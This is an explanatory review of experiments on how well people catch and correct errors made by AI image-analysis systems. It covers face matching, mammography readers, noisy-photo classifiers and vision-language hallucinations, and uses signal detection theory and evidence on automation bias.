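# Can people catch and correct the errors of AI image analysis?

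## What counts as catching an error, and how is it measured?

AI image analysis uses machine learning to turn pictures into decisions, or into information for a decision. Phones use it to sort photographs, border agencies to compare travellers with their passport pictures, and hospitals to help read X-rays and other scans. A vision model is an AI system that takes images as input and returns a label, a location, a match, a score or a written description. Vision models make mistakes, so organisations that deploy them often appoint a reviewer, a person who examines the output and may accept, reject or change it. The law sometimes requires human oversight, as Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act does for high-risk AI systems. But Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) note in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that such oversight can easily fail and can even add errors. Experiments can measure how often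 reviewers succeed, but their results are hard to compare without some agreement on what counts as success.

### What a wrong output looks like

A photo classifier picks a label from a fixed list. If it labels a photo of a husky "wolf", a person who knows dogs can see at a glance that the label is wrong.

A face matcher converts the faces in two pictures into strings of numbers, computes how similar the strings are, and reports a match when the similarity score passes a threshold that the operator has chosen. Two strangers who look alike can score above the threshold, which produces a false positive, and two photographs of the same person can score below it, which produces a false negative. A stricter threshold produces fewer false positives, but those that remain involve the pairs of strangers that the algorithm scores as most alike.

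A system that reads scans typically marks suspicious regions. Here a false positive is a mark on healthy tissue, and a false negative is a tumour with no mark on it. A false negative is unusual to review because the reviewer has no mark to disagree with.

Medicine measures such systems by sensitivity, the share of diseased cases that a reader or a model finds, and specificity, the share of healthy cases that it clears. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a test of Google's mammography system on 115,973 British mammograms. The system had a sensitivity of 0.541 and a specificity of 0.943, compared with 0.437 and 0.952 for the first human reader of the same scans. The sensitivities look low partly because the researchers followed the women for 39 months and so counted cancers that surfaced well after the scan.

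An output is wrong only relative to some standard of truth, and that standard varies. Researchers who build face-matching tests know who is in each picture, while those who work with mammograms rely on pathology results or years of follow-up.

### Reviewing an output and debugging a model

Output review means checking one result at a time, such as one face match or one scan. Debugging means finding and fixing a fault in the model that causes many wrong outputs. Gaube and colleagues make a similar distinction between a radiologist who overrides a single output by correcting an AI-generated report on one patient and a designer who watches the model's performance drift over many cases and eventually retrains it.

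Correcting a single output and finding a flaw in the model require different evidence. A reviewer who sees one husky labelled "wolf" can correct the label, but would need to see more errors, such as fifty mislabelled huskies all photographed in snow, to suspect that the model has learned to recognise snow. A reviewer who sees outputs one at a time may never notice the pattern. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives an example from outside imaging. Hundreds of American hospitals deployed the Epic Sepsis Model, a warning system, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two thirds of the sepsis episodes, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians had been handling the alerts one patient at a time, so they could not see how the model performed across a population.

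In output review, the reviewer has to notice that something is wrong, decide to overrule the model, and supply the right answer. A radiologist can fail at any of these steps by missing the error in a report, doubting the model's diagnosis but deferring to it anyway, or replacing it with another wrong one.

Most experiments record less than this. When the only possible answers are "same person" and "different people", rejecting a wrong answer automatically gives the right one, so the experiment can't measure correction separately. A final answer also doesn't show whether a reviewer who accepted an error had doubts first. In what follows, a reviewer catches an error when she rejects a wrong output, whatever she replaces it with.

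### Two rates, and why accuracy is not enough

Consider an invented case. A vision model produces 100 outputs, 20 of them wrong, and a reviewer goes through them all.

| | Reviewer rejects | Reviewer accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model is wrong | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Model is right | 8 | 72 | 80 |

The catch rate is the share of the model's wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects, here 14 of 20, or 70%. The wrongful override rate is the share of the model's correct outputs that the reviewer rejects or changes for the worse, here 8 of 80, or 10%. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, uses the common terms "over-reliance" for accepting an incorrect output and "under-reliance" for rejecting a correct one.

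Overall accuracy, or how often a reviewer decides correctly, is a poor measure of how well she catches errors. The reviewer in the invented case decides correctly 86 times in 100, rejecting 14 wrong outputs and accepting 72 correct ones. A second reviewer who rejects 6 of the wrong outputs and none of the correct ones also decides correctly 86 times in 100, but his catch rate is 30% and he misses eight more errors than she does. Since most outputs of a decent model are correct, overall accuracy depends mainly on how a reviewer treats the correct ones.

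This happens with real people too. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people whether used cars were overpriced. Participants saw photographs, technical specifications and the verdict of an AI system that was right 75% of the time, by the standard of three automotive experts. One group saw only the verdict. Another also saw what the system had concluded from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone, with written explanations. Accuracy was higher with the richer display, at 66.9% against 61.8%. The catch rate was lower, at 35.4% against 43.8%. People with more information in front of them simply agreed with the AI more often, and since it was usually right, their scores rose. (Both groups would have done better by accepting every verdict. When review lowers total error is a question for later.)

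The drop in catch rate is uncertain. The differences among the four versions of the display were small enough to be chance. When Mishra and colleagues pooled the groups, those that saw the separate assessments caught 35.8% of errors and those that did not caught 41.9%, a difference that was barely statistically significant. It is safer to conclude that accuracy improved with no sign that people had become better at spotting errors.

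### Separating skill from suspicion

Catch rate and wrongful override rate have to be read together, because anyone can reach a catch rate of 100% by rejecting everything. The goal is to measure how well a reviewer tells wrong outputs from right ones, apart from any general readiness to reject. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, separates the two. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed applying it to people who oversee AI.

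The theory supposes that every output arouses some amount of suspicion in the reviewer. Correct outputs arouse varying amounts, which form a bell curve. Wrong outputs form a second bell curve, further along the scale if the reviewer has any skill, and overlapping with the first. The reviewer draws a line somewhere on the scale and rejects whatever falls beyond it. Two numbers then describe her:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

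c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

H is the catch rate, F is the wrongful override rate, and z is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. Discriminability, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations. When it is zero, the reviewer is guessing. Response bias, c, is the position of her line relative to the midpoint between the peaks. With the formulas written this way, a positive c means she leans towards accepting and a negative c means she leans towards rejecting.

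For the first invented reviewer, z(0.70) is 0.524 and z(0.10) is −1.282, so d′ is about 1.81 and c is about 0.38. These values indicate fair skill and a lean towards acceptance. If she became more suspicious and moved her threshold to the midpoint, without getting better at telling correct outputs from errors, she would catch about 16 of the 20 errors instead of 14, but she would also reject about 15 correct outputs instead of 8.

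The same arithmetic applied to the used-car experiment gives a d′ of about 0.31 for the plain display and 0.38 for the rich one, both very low, while c rises from 0.31 to 0.56. Most of the change was in people's willingness to accept. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) extends the warning to designs with equal accuracy, under which people can still demand different amounts of evidence.

Equally skilled reviewers can have very different patterns of error. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) showed face pairs to 801 untrained people. On the easiest group of false matches, their d′ was 1.81, the same as the invented reviewer's. Yet they rejected about 91% of the false matches and also about a third of the true ones, which gives a c of −0.46. (The paper prints it as +0.46 because its formulas score "same person" answers instead of rejections,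 which reverses the sign.)

The formulas assume that both bell curves have the same width. They also break down when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite. Such rates are common when one person judges only a dozen cases. Edakoth and colleagues avoided this problem by pooling answers across reviewers. Another common remedy is to add half a case to each count and one case to each total. With that adjustment, the second invented reviewer, who never rejected a correct output, has a d′ of about 2.0 and a c of about 1.5. He is no worse than his colleague at telling good outputs from bad, but he rarely rejects any.

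### Automation bias

A reviewer who hardly ever objects may be showing automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion and discount evidence against it. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes a definition from early aviation research that describes people using automated cues as a substitute for "vigilant information seeking and processing". Automation bias includes both commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong suggestion, and omission errors, in which a person fails to notice a problem because the machine reported nothing.

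In *Automation*, a report to NASA from the 1990s, Skitka tested 80 students on simulated flight tasks. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave wrong instructions for another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the experimenters had told them that the aid was fallible and their gauges were always accurate. They still gave more correct responses overall, 88.67 against 83.68, because the aid was right about the other 88 events.

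When people read images with AI, an omission error is a failure to look properly where the model has left no mark. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tracked the eyes of ten British breast-screening readers as they read 60 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, the same 60 with it. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, and their eyes settled on slightly fewer points per second. On 14 false alarms, they improved, clearing 39% with AI compared with 21% without it. They always read without AI first, so practice may explain some of the improvement, but it is unlikely to explain the fall. A single catch rate for both kinds of error would average the large loss with the gain and hide the difference between them.

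### How the design of an experiment shapes the result

The 71% matters as much as the 39% because readers missed some of these cancers even without AI, and those misses can't be attributed to it. An accepted error is evidence of automation bias only if the reviewer would have done better alone, so experiments on automation bias need an unaided comparison. The experiments above differ on this and on two other design choices.

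| Experiment | Does the reviewer see the model's answer? | Unaided comparison | Share of outputs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edakoth and colleagues | No | Every judgement is unaided | 9 of 12 face pairs |
| Mishra and colleagues | Yes | None | 4 of 16 cars |
| Taib and colleagues | Yes, in the second round | Same readers, six weeks earlier | 28 of 60 mammograms |
| Skitka | Yes | Separate group | 12 of 100 events |

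Edakoth and colleagues hid the model's answer, so they measured whether people can see the error at all. They did not measure any influence the answer would have had, and they warn that staff who see the answer may catch fewer false matches.

When reviewers do see the AI's answer, its timing affects how precisely researchers can measure its influence. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people made decisions in sequence, typically giving their own answer before seeing the AI's. Four experiments showed the advice from the start, and some used both approaches. An initial answer lets researchers classify the results more precisely. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), for instance, counts over-reliance only when a person was right, saw wrong advice and switched. Without an initial answer, researchers can estimate the advice's influence by comparing people who received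 it with a group that didn't. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses both methods. Asking for an initial answer is more exact, but someone who has already committed to an answer is in a different position from a radiologist who opens a scan with the model's marks already on it.

Experimenters include many wrong outputs in their tests because if a model erred once in 100 scans, a set of 60 would probably contain no error to catch. But people who meet errors constantly may start to expect them. Edakoth and colleagues acknowledge that showing three false matches for every true one may have pushed their reviewers towards answering "different people". Sánchez makes a related criticism of a well-known mammography experiment in which a simulated AI gave wrong suggestions on 12 of 40 test cases, a far higher rate than that of systems in clinical use. He thinks the experiment shows that radiologists can be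 misled, but not how often this happens in routine screening. This problem affects the signal detection measure c more than d′, because a reviewer can change her threshold for calling an output wrong as soon as she senses how common errors are. In theory, that change doesn't affect d′.

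## How often do untrained people catch a vision model's mistakes?

Most adults can name what is in an ordinary photograph, so they should have little trouble rejecting a wrong label on one. Comparing strangers' faces is harder. *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) puts the usual error rate for this task above 10%, although people recognise familiar faces very well. Most experiments with untrained reviewers use either ordinary photographs or strangers' faces. In a newer group of experiments, people check written descriptions of images.

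### Predicting which photographs will fool a classifier

*Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019) describes eight experiments in which the psychologists Zhenglong Zhou and Chaz Firestone tested whether people can predict when a classifier will go wrong. They used pictures generated or altered to make a classifier fail. In the first experiment, 200 people looked at 48 such images, which AlexNet, an influential early classifier, had mistaken for familiar objects such as a pinwheel or a bagel. Each image appeared with two labels, the one AlexNet had given it and one from another image in the set, and people had to guess which was AlexNet's. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported that the roughly 1,800 participants across the eight experiments agreed with the machines far more often than chance would predict. They did so even with handwritten digits that a person could still read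 easily, such as a 6 with a few stray dashes beside it.

The result depended on the choice of images. In a reply, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020), researchers generated their own patterns, which looked like television static but which classifiers confidently assigned to everyday categories. They showed people three patterns at a time and asked which best matched a given category. People agreed with the classifiers no more often than by chance.

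*When will AI misclassify?* (2023) used unaltered photographs that fool many different classifiers, such as a bird whose shadow leads them to label it a sundial, or a straw beach umbrella labeled as a broom. Such pictures are rare in ordinary photo libraries. In the first of five experiments, people accurately predicted which photographs machines would get wrong. In the next three, they also predicted what the wrong answer would be, so they were not just picking out odd-looking pictures. Those four experiments offered two options at a time. In the fifth, people saw a continuous stream of single photographs, as a real reviewer might, and could still anticipate the errors.

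Nobody in these experiments had to accept or reject a model's output. An attentive person would presumably catch a very high share of errors in clear everyday photographs, since anyone who can see the bird will reject the label "sundial". Predicting errors could help someone who has ten thousand labels to check and time for only two hundred, because they could start with the pictures that look likely to be mislabelled. How well this would work depends on how many of the model's errors have a visible cause. The experiments used photographs selected because they fool many classifiers, and errors peculiar to one model may be harder to predict.

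### Overruling an assistant on noisy photographs

Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2022), in *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, asked 132 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to sort 256 photographs into 16 categories such as bear, bottle and truck. The researchers had made most of the photographs harder to see by adding one of seven levels of visual noise. Beside 192 of the 256 photographs, people saw a classifier's answer as a grid of the 16 categories, with darker green for those it rated more probable. They sorted the other 64 without help. Each person had one of three versions of the classifier, which the researchers had trained to be worse than people at the task, about as good, or better.

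People did better with the classifier than without it in all three groups, including the group whose classifier was less accurate than they were. Their scores with it came close to the researchers' theoretical ceiling, which counts a picture as correct if either the person or the classifier would have got it right. To reach that ceiling, a person would have to know every time which of the two to believe.

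Tejeda Lemus and colleagues conclude that people showed no automation bias, but their test was lenient. They defined automation bias as choosing the classifier's answer every time, which would make a person's accuracy equal to the classifier's. A person could therefore follow a fair number of wrong answers and still pass. People using the weakest classifier were clearly more accurate than it was, but with the two better classifiers, their accuracy was much closer to the classifier's. The paper does not separately report how often people caught the classifier's mistakes.

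The experiment also gave people a lot of help. They were sorting familiar everyday objects and had to rate their confidence in each answer, which may have made them think more carefully. After every picture, the screen showed the correct category while the classifier's answer was still visible. Over 192 assisted pictures, people could learn what sort of noise confused the classifier and how far to trust a pale green square. By contrast, a border officer who lets an impostor through usually never finds out. The authors offer familiarity, confidence ratings and feedback as reasons why their result differs from earlier ones, but they did not remove any of the three to see whether performance would drop.

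### Checking what a model writes about a picture

A vision-language model takes an image and some text and answers in text. Its mistakes are harder to pick out than a wrong label, because one false detail can appear in an otherwise correct paragraph. Researchers call such fluent but false statements hallucinations.

Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents*, recorded the brain activity of 27 people, mostly students, as they checked sentences that a small vision-language model had written about 60 photographs. Each photograph had one true sentence and one containing a hallucination. Participants saw a photograph for six seconds. After it disappeared, they read a sentence one word at a time and decided whether it matched the photograph.

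People judged 84.3% of the 120 sentences correctly. They caught 91% of false statements about how things relate to each other, 89% of those about which objects are present, and 86% of those about attributes such as number or state, differences small enough to be chance. All three figures exceed the overall score, which implies that people did worse on the true sentences, wrongly rejecting about a fifth of them. That gives a d′ of roughly 2.0, with a slight bias towards rejecting sentences. This is a good result for people working from memory, and they might have done better with the photograph in front of them. But half of the sentences were false, and participants knew they were supposed to look for errors.

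The recordings also suggest that, on average, people who accepted an error had not noticed it, rather than noticing it and letting it pass. When participants caught a hallucination, the false word produced a stronger response within about a fifth of a second than an accurate word did. Hallucinations they accepted lacked this early increase. If people have no doubts about the errors they miss, encouraging them to voice doubts would not help them catch those errors.

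The participants in that experiment judged plain sentences. A model that also gives a verdict can do more damage. Zhang, Xu and Pan (2025), in *Experiment Report*, had 276 people look for faults in screenshots of video games, such as missing textures or objects passing through walls. For half of the screenshots, GPT-4o, a vision-language model from OpenAI, described the scene and named any faults it found. People earned 41.3% of the available points without help or background documents, and 62.7% with GPT-4o's help.

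The picture changed when GPT-4o was wrong. The table gives the share of points that people earned without background documents.

| GPT-4o's mistake | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong description and wrong verdict | 30.6% | 9.8% |
| Correct description, wrong verdict | 37.0% | 51.7% |
| Missed a fault | 34.8% | 24.6% |
| Reported a fault that was not there | 27.3% | 26.3% |

A wrong verdict did the most harm when a wrong description supported it. When the description was accurate, people did better than they would have alone, perhaps because they could check the verdict against it. The last two rows resemble the results of the experiment by Taib and colleagues, in which the AI's misses harmed breast-screening readers' performance but its false alarms did not. Giving people the game's design documents and explanations of possible faults raised the 9.8% to 18.4%, still well below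 what people managed unaided.

These numbers are uncertain. In the team's own tests, GPT-4o identified faults correctly 97.1% of the time. At that rate, it would have made only about six wrong judgements among the 200 screenshots in each condition of the experiment. Each condition also used different screenshots, so a few unusually difficult ones could explain part of the gap. The direction of the effect is believable, but its size could easily differ with other screenshots.

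Some people who rely on a vision model's image descriptions cannot check them against the picture. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, studied blind and low-vision people, who use vision-language models to read labels, choose clothes and find their way around. A model may misread "6mg" on a medicine packet as "8mg", with no sign of the mistake in the description. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research in which blind users of an object-detection tool identified only about half of its errors.

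To help people spot errors, a prototype asked three models the same question three times each, then summarised where the nine descriptions agreed and differed. Fifteen blind and low-vision participants identified 4.9 times as many unreliable claims with this summary as with a single description. They also rated the models as less reliable, so greater suspicion may account for some of the gain. However, if all three models misread an image in the same way, the summary will present the mistake as a point of agreement.

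Blind participants in *Say It My Way* (2026) compared answers from different apps when accuracy mattered, walked up to objects and touched them, and left questions about medication to a sighted person. But they generally trusted answers that matched their expectations, so they were likely to miss plausible errors.

### 801 people and four face recognition algorithms

People are only moderately good at matching faces, while face-matching software now makes very few mistakes. The fullest recent test of untrained reviewers is an experiment by Edakoth and colleagues, funded by the US Department of Homeland Security. They took four commercial algorithms of similar accuracy and looked for pairs of strangers that each one would wrongly match.

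The algorithms score similarity on different scales, so to compare them, the researchers worked out the thresholds at which each would wrongly match one in 1,000 pairs of different people, one in 10,000, one in 100,000 and one in a million. These four thresholds mark off three bands. A pair in the lowest band passes only the most lenient threshold, while a pair in the highest band scores high enough to pass all but the strictest.

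After removing twins, the researchers had almost nine million comparisons to choose from. They took the three highest-scoring pairs of strangers from each band for each algorithm, with one substitution to avoid showing the same person twice. They added the three true matches with the lowest scores above all three bands. Each of the 801 reviewers saw the 12 pairs for one algorithm on a tablet, in random order. They had no training or time limit and did not see the algorithm's decisions. They rated each pair on a seven-point scale, from absolutely certain that the faces belonged to different people to absolutely certain that they belonged to the same person.

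| Band | Algorithm's rate of false matches | False matches that reviewers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% | 1.81 |
| Middle | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | about 10% | 1.70 |
| Highest | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 21% | 1.24 |

(The middle percentage follows from the paper's values for d′ and c.)

Untrained people can catch most of these errors, even the hardest. Their catch rate fell from about 91% in the lowest band to 79% in the highest, so the share of false matches they missed more than doubled, from about 9% to 21%. In their discussion, Edakoth and colleagues write instead that detection rates "dropped by more than half". The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to employ reviewers, because a drop of more than half would have left them catching fewer than 46% of the errors.

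Nearly all of the decline in d′ came between the middle and highest bands. The margins of error for the two lower bands overlap. This suggests that people hardly notice the difference between a moderate resemblance and a slightly stronger one, but begin to struggle with the pairs that the algorithms score as most alike. A stricter threshold still lets fewer errors through overall, because it removes false matches much faster than reviewers get worse at spotting them.

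Edakoth and colleagues also report that reviewers leaned less towards "different people" in the highest band. This shift follows from how response bias (c) is calculated. The researchers used the same true matches for every band, so the wrongful override rate was also the same, and c has to change when the catch rate falls and that rate doesn't. Reviewers can't have adopted a different standard for the highest band, because the pairs came in random order and nobody knew which band a pair belonged to.

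Reviewers did much worse on the true matches, accepting only 67% of them. The algorithms had matched all these pairs correctly, so in a real system the reviewers would have overturned a third of the correct answers. Several features of the design make this number worse than it would be in practice. The true matches were the lowest-scoring ones available, and their photographs were taken on different days. Answers of "I am not sure" counted as "different people", which lowers acceptance of true matches and inflates the catch rate. The surplus of pairs showing different people may have had the same two effects. Even so, some of the reviewers' success with false matches came from their readiness to reject pairs. This would cause trouble in an airport, where almost every traveller is holding his or her own passport.

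### Do some algorithms make errors that are easier to catch?

The four algorithms were about equally accurate, but some algorithms' errors seemed easier to catch than others'. In the highest band, the paper's figures imply that reviewers accepted roughly 17% of the false matches from algorithms A and D, 24% of those from B and 29% of those from C. The d′ values ranged from 1.06 for C to 1.44 for D. In the two lower bands, the algorithms were hard to tell apart on this measure.

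Edakoth and colleagues suggest that organisations should consider this when they buy an algorithm. If two products make equally few mistakes, the better choice is the one whose mistakes a person can notice. Some algorithms' mistakes may be easier to notice because algorithms differ in which features of a face they rely on. One that relies on much the same features as people do will tend to confuse strangers whom people also confuse, whereas one that relies on other features may match two faces that look obviously different to a person.

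The idea is good, but this experiment supports it only weakly. Each algorithm contributed only three pairs to the highest band, and some pairs appeared under more than one algorithm. About 200 people judged each set, so the study measures precisely how hard those pairs are, but it provides much less information about the thousands of other false matches that each algorithm would make. A single pair of extraordinary lookalikes could account for most of algorithm C's poor result. A buyer would want to see the same ranking with fifty or a hundred pairs per algorithm before paying more for D.

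### When reviewers know what the algorithm decided

In most real systems, the reviewer knows that the software has declared a match. In one earlier experiment on the effect of such knowledge, Fysh and Bindemann (2018) showed people pairs of faces with labels from a fictitious algorithm. The labels were correct on 60% of trials, wrong on 20% and "unresolved" on the rest. According to Hua, Hancock and Carragher's *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025), people were more accurate when the label was correct and less accurate when it was wrong, even when the experimenters told them to ignore it.

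Howard and colleagues repeated the test with 376 volunteers in Maryland and kept 343 after a screening question about celebrities. Everyone judged the same 12 pairs of faces on paper. One group saw only the faces. The others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", and were told that it came from a computer or from another human. Each pair carried one label for half of these volunteers and the opposite label for the other half, so the labels were right half the time.

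| Label next to the faces | True matches called "same" | Strangers called "same" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% |

People accepted 25% of the strangers as a match when shown a false "same person" label, compared with 19% when they had no label. The label therefore reduced the catch rate from 81% to 75%, a real but fairly small loss, and most people still overruled the label. The clearest statistical evidence comes from comparing the same volunteers under the two labels, where they accepted 25% with one and 17% with the other. The difference between either figure and that of the unlabelled group is less certain.

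Howard and colleagues used signal detection theory to examine why this happens. Fysh and Bindemann had proposed that a label draws attention away from the faces. If so, a label should make people worse at telling matches from strangers, which would lower d′. It was 1.39 without a label, 1.38 with "different people" and 1.24 with "same person", with overlapping margins of error. Response bias did shift reliably. The label seems to change how much resemblance people require before they call two faces the same, without much changing how well they can tell the faces apart. For borderline pairs, the label was enough to change "I am not sure" to "I am somewhat certain this is the same person".

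Volunteers were swayed to the same extent whether the labels came from a person or a computer, even though more of them distrusted other people's ability to identify a face (18%) than a computer's (8%). At least in this task, "automation bias" may reflect a general willingness to follow someone else's answer rather than a particular trust in computers.

A similar effect on the hardest pairs in the experiment by Edakoth and colleagues would raise the share of accepted false matches from 21% to about 27%. The real figure could be higher, because the labels Howard's volunteers followed were wrong half the time. People who work with a good algorithm repeatedly see it get the right answer, so they have more reason to defer to it.

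Working conditions can make people rely more on the algorithm. Hua and colleagues found this effect under time pressure, and Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found it when masks covered part of the face. In both cases, people could learn less from the faces themselves, so the algorithm's answer influenced them more. Hurried checks and poor views of a face are common where face recognition is used.

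### Candidate lists and wrongful arrests

A passport check involves one pair of faces, but police investigators usually search a database with a picture of an unknown person and get back a list of the most similar faces. White and colleagues tested this arrangement in 2015. According to a summary by Howard and colleagues, participants compared a face with eight candidates that an algorithm had selected, and they were correct less than 70% of the time. Many of their errors involved picking a stranger of the same demographic group. A list is harder than a single pair because the software has already removed everyone who looks different. The person in the picture may also not be in the database, in which case every face on the list belongs to a lookalike.

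Edakoth and colleagues cite press reports of wrongful arrests in Detroit and New York as reasons to doubt that human review works as intended. In the best-known Detroit case, police arrested Robert Williams, an innocent man, in January 2020 over the theft of watches from a shop. A face recognition search had linked a still from the shop's surveillance video to his driving licence photograph. Police then showed a set of photographs to a security contractor, who had watched the video but had not witnessed the theft, and she picked out Williams.

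The contractor's choice added very little evidence, although on paper a person had confirmed the computer's answer. The search had found Williams because he resembled the man in the video, so anyone comparing the two faces was likely to see a resemblance. An alibi, a phone record or a witness who had seen the thief in person would have been a much better check, because none of these depends on the similarity that produced the false match.

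The laboratory experiments can't show how often such failures occur, but they suggest that checking a police match is harder than the task Edakoth and colleagues set. The researchers used sharp, evenly lit photographs taken from the front, while a surveillance still may be dark, blurred and shot from above. They drew their lookalikes from about 2,000 people. A police database may hold millions, and the more faces it contains, the closer the best accidental match will be. The researchers expect that stricter thresholds would make errors harder to catch on candidate lists too. They also expect reviewers to do even worse on false matches that pass thresholds stricter than one in a million, but their collection had too few of these to test.

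Real errors are also rare, and a reviewer may go through hundreds of correct matches before meeting a wrong one. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (2024) found that software can help people notice the occasional impostor in this situation, but can also bias them. A reviewer using the software will do better than either would alone only if she corrects its mistakes and defers to it when she would be wrong. People fell well short of that in the few earlier one-to-one matching experiments that the paper reviews.

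Reviewers at work can have advantages over the volunteers, who had only two photographs and a scale to mark. Trained examiners compare faces feature by feature and would probably catch more false matches. A border officer can question the traveller or request a second document, and a detective can find out where a suspect was on the day of the crime.

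## Do medical experts notice when AI misreads a scan?

Many radiologists now read scans with an AI system's opinion on the screen. They have years of training, unlike the untrained reviewers in the face-matching experiments, but their images are also harder to judge. A harmless shadow on a mammogram can look like cancer even to a good reader, and a small tumour can look like ordinary tissue. When researchers have shown radiologists wrong AI output, the effect on their readings has ranged from very large to none, depending mostly on the kind of mistake and the reader's experience.

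### The 2023 mammography experiment

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated the AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the rest, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* gives the size and average experience of the three groups of radiologists.

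| Group | Average experience with mammograms | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | almost 11 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The beginners' accuracy was 60 percentage points lower when the AI's suggestion was wrong than when it was right. This gap combines any benefit from the right suggestions with any harm from the wrong ones. The researchers acknowledged that they had not tested unaided reading, so nobody knows how many of these mammograms the radiologists would have rated correctly on their own. If the beginners would have rated 50% correctly alone, the right suggestions helped them by about 30 points and the wrong ones hurt them by about 30. If they would have rated 70% correctly, the harm was about 50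 points. The 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may also have been harder than the other 28.

The results are still good evidence that the suggestions influenced people. When the suggestion was right, all three groups scored about 80%, even though the most experienced radiologists had been reading mammograms for about ten years longer than the least experienced. Beginners are unlikely to score that well unaided. They gave their own skill a median rating of 2 out of 10 and the AI's accuracy a 9, so they had reason to copy it. Experience made a difference only when the suggestion was wrong.

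Inexperienced participants were especially prone to follow suggestions that overstated the danger. They averaged 4.0 on the researchers' measure of how far such suggestions raised ratings, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced group and 1.2 for the very experienced group.

Radiologists may have caught more errors than the last column of the table shows, because a radiologist who rejected the AI's wrong category but then chose another wrong one counted as incorrect. Neighbouring BI-RADS categories can also be hard to tell apart, so a wrong suggestion may look reasonable.

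### Cancers that the AI leaves unmarked

The eye-tracking experiment by Taib and colleagues also tested readers without AI, which Dratsch's did not, and it used a real product from Lunit. Its ten readers had a median of 14 years' experience. With the AI, their median sensitivity on the cancers it missed fell from 71% to 39%, but they cleared more of the healthy cases it had falsely flagged. The test set contained 14 cancers the AI missed, 14 healthy cases it falsely flagged, 26 cancers it marked correctly and six healthy cases it correctly left unmarked.

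The gaze data may explain the missed cancers. On those cases, the readers' eyes paused on a spot (a fixation) 0.44 times per second with the AI and 0.47 times per second without it. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the team's interpretation that "reduced search effort and fewer pauses occurred" when the AI failed to highlight the right area.

Readers made only one fixation fewer every 33 seconds, though, or about one fewer per mammogram, since they typically took 25 to 34 seconds over each. A 6% drop in fixations can't account for the loss of almost half their sensitivity unless the missing fixations were the ones that would have landed on the tumour, and an average rate doesn't show where readers looked. A reader who looked at a tumour but dismissed it because the AI hadn't marked it could have almost the same rate as one who never looked there. A reminder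 to search the whole breast might help the reader who never looked at the tumour, but would do little for the one who dismissed it.

Another change in gaze was even smaller, with average fixations shortening from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. The team's conference abstract and Hall attribute this to the false alarms, but AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* attributes it to the missed cancers.

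The team also found that fixations changed only when the AI was wrong. This is odd because the readers did not know which suggestions were wrong. Perhaps the cases the AI misread were more ambiguous, so its opinion had more influence on how readers examined them. The experiment may also have been too small to detect similar changes in the other cases.

The fixed order of the two rounds is a more serious problem. Every reader worked without the AI first, and in the second round they judged fewer mammograms suspicious. They flagged 39% of the cancers the AI missed, down from 71%, and 61% of the healthy cases it falsely marked, down from 79%. A greater reluctance to flag anything could explain both the lower sensitivity and the higher specificity. The AI may have caused that reluctance, or it may have come from reading the same set a second time. The researchers could have separated the two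 by having half the readers start with the AI. Results for the 26 cancers that the AI marked would also help, because a general reluctance should have lowered sensitivity there too. The larger change on the missed cancers suggests that the absence of a mark had its own effect, but there were only 14 cases of each kind.

The readers' improvement on false alarms is less surprising given how the product presents its findings. It marked any area that scored at least 10 out of 100 for suspicion. On one healthy woman's mammogram, it displayed three marks, two with a score of 35 and one with a score of 10. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious without the AI, and only two did so with it. A score of 35 may well have reassured them. The researchers counted such marks as false alarms, but a reader could sensibly take them to mean that the AI had rated the spot as only mildly suspicious.

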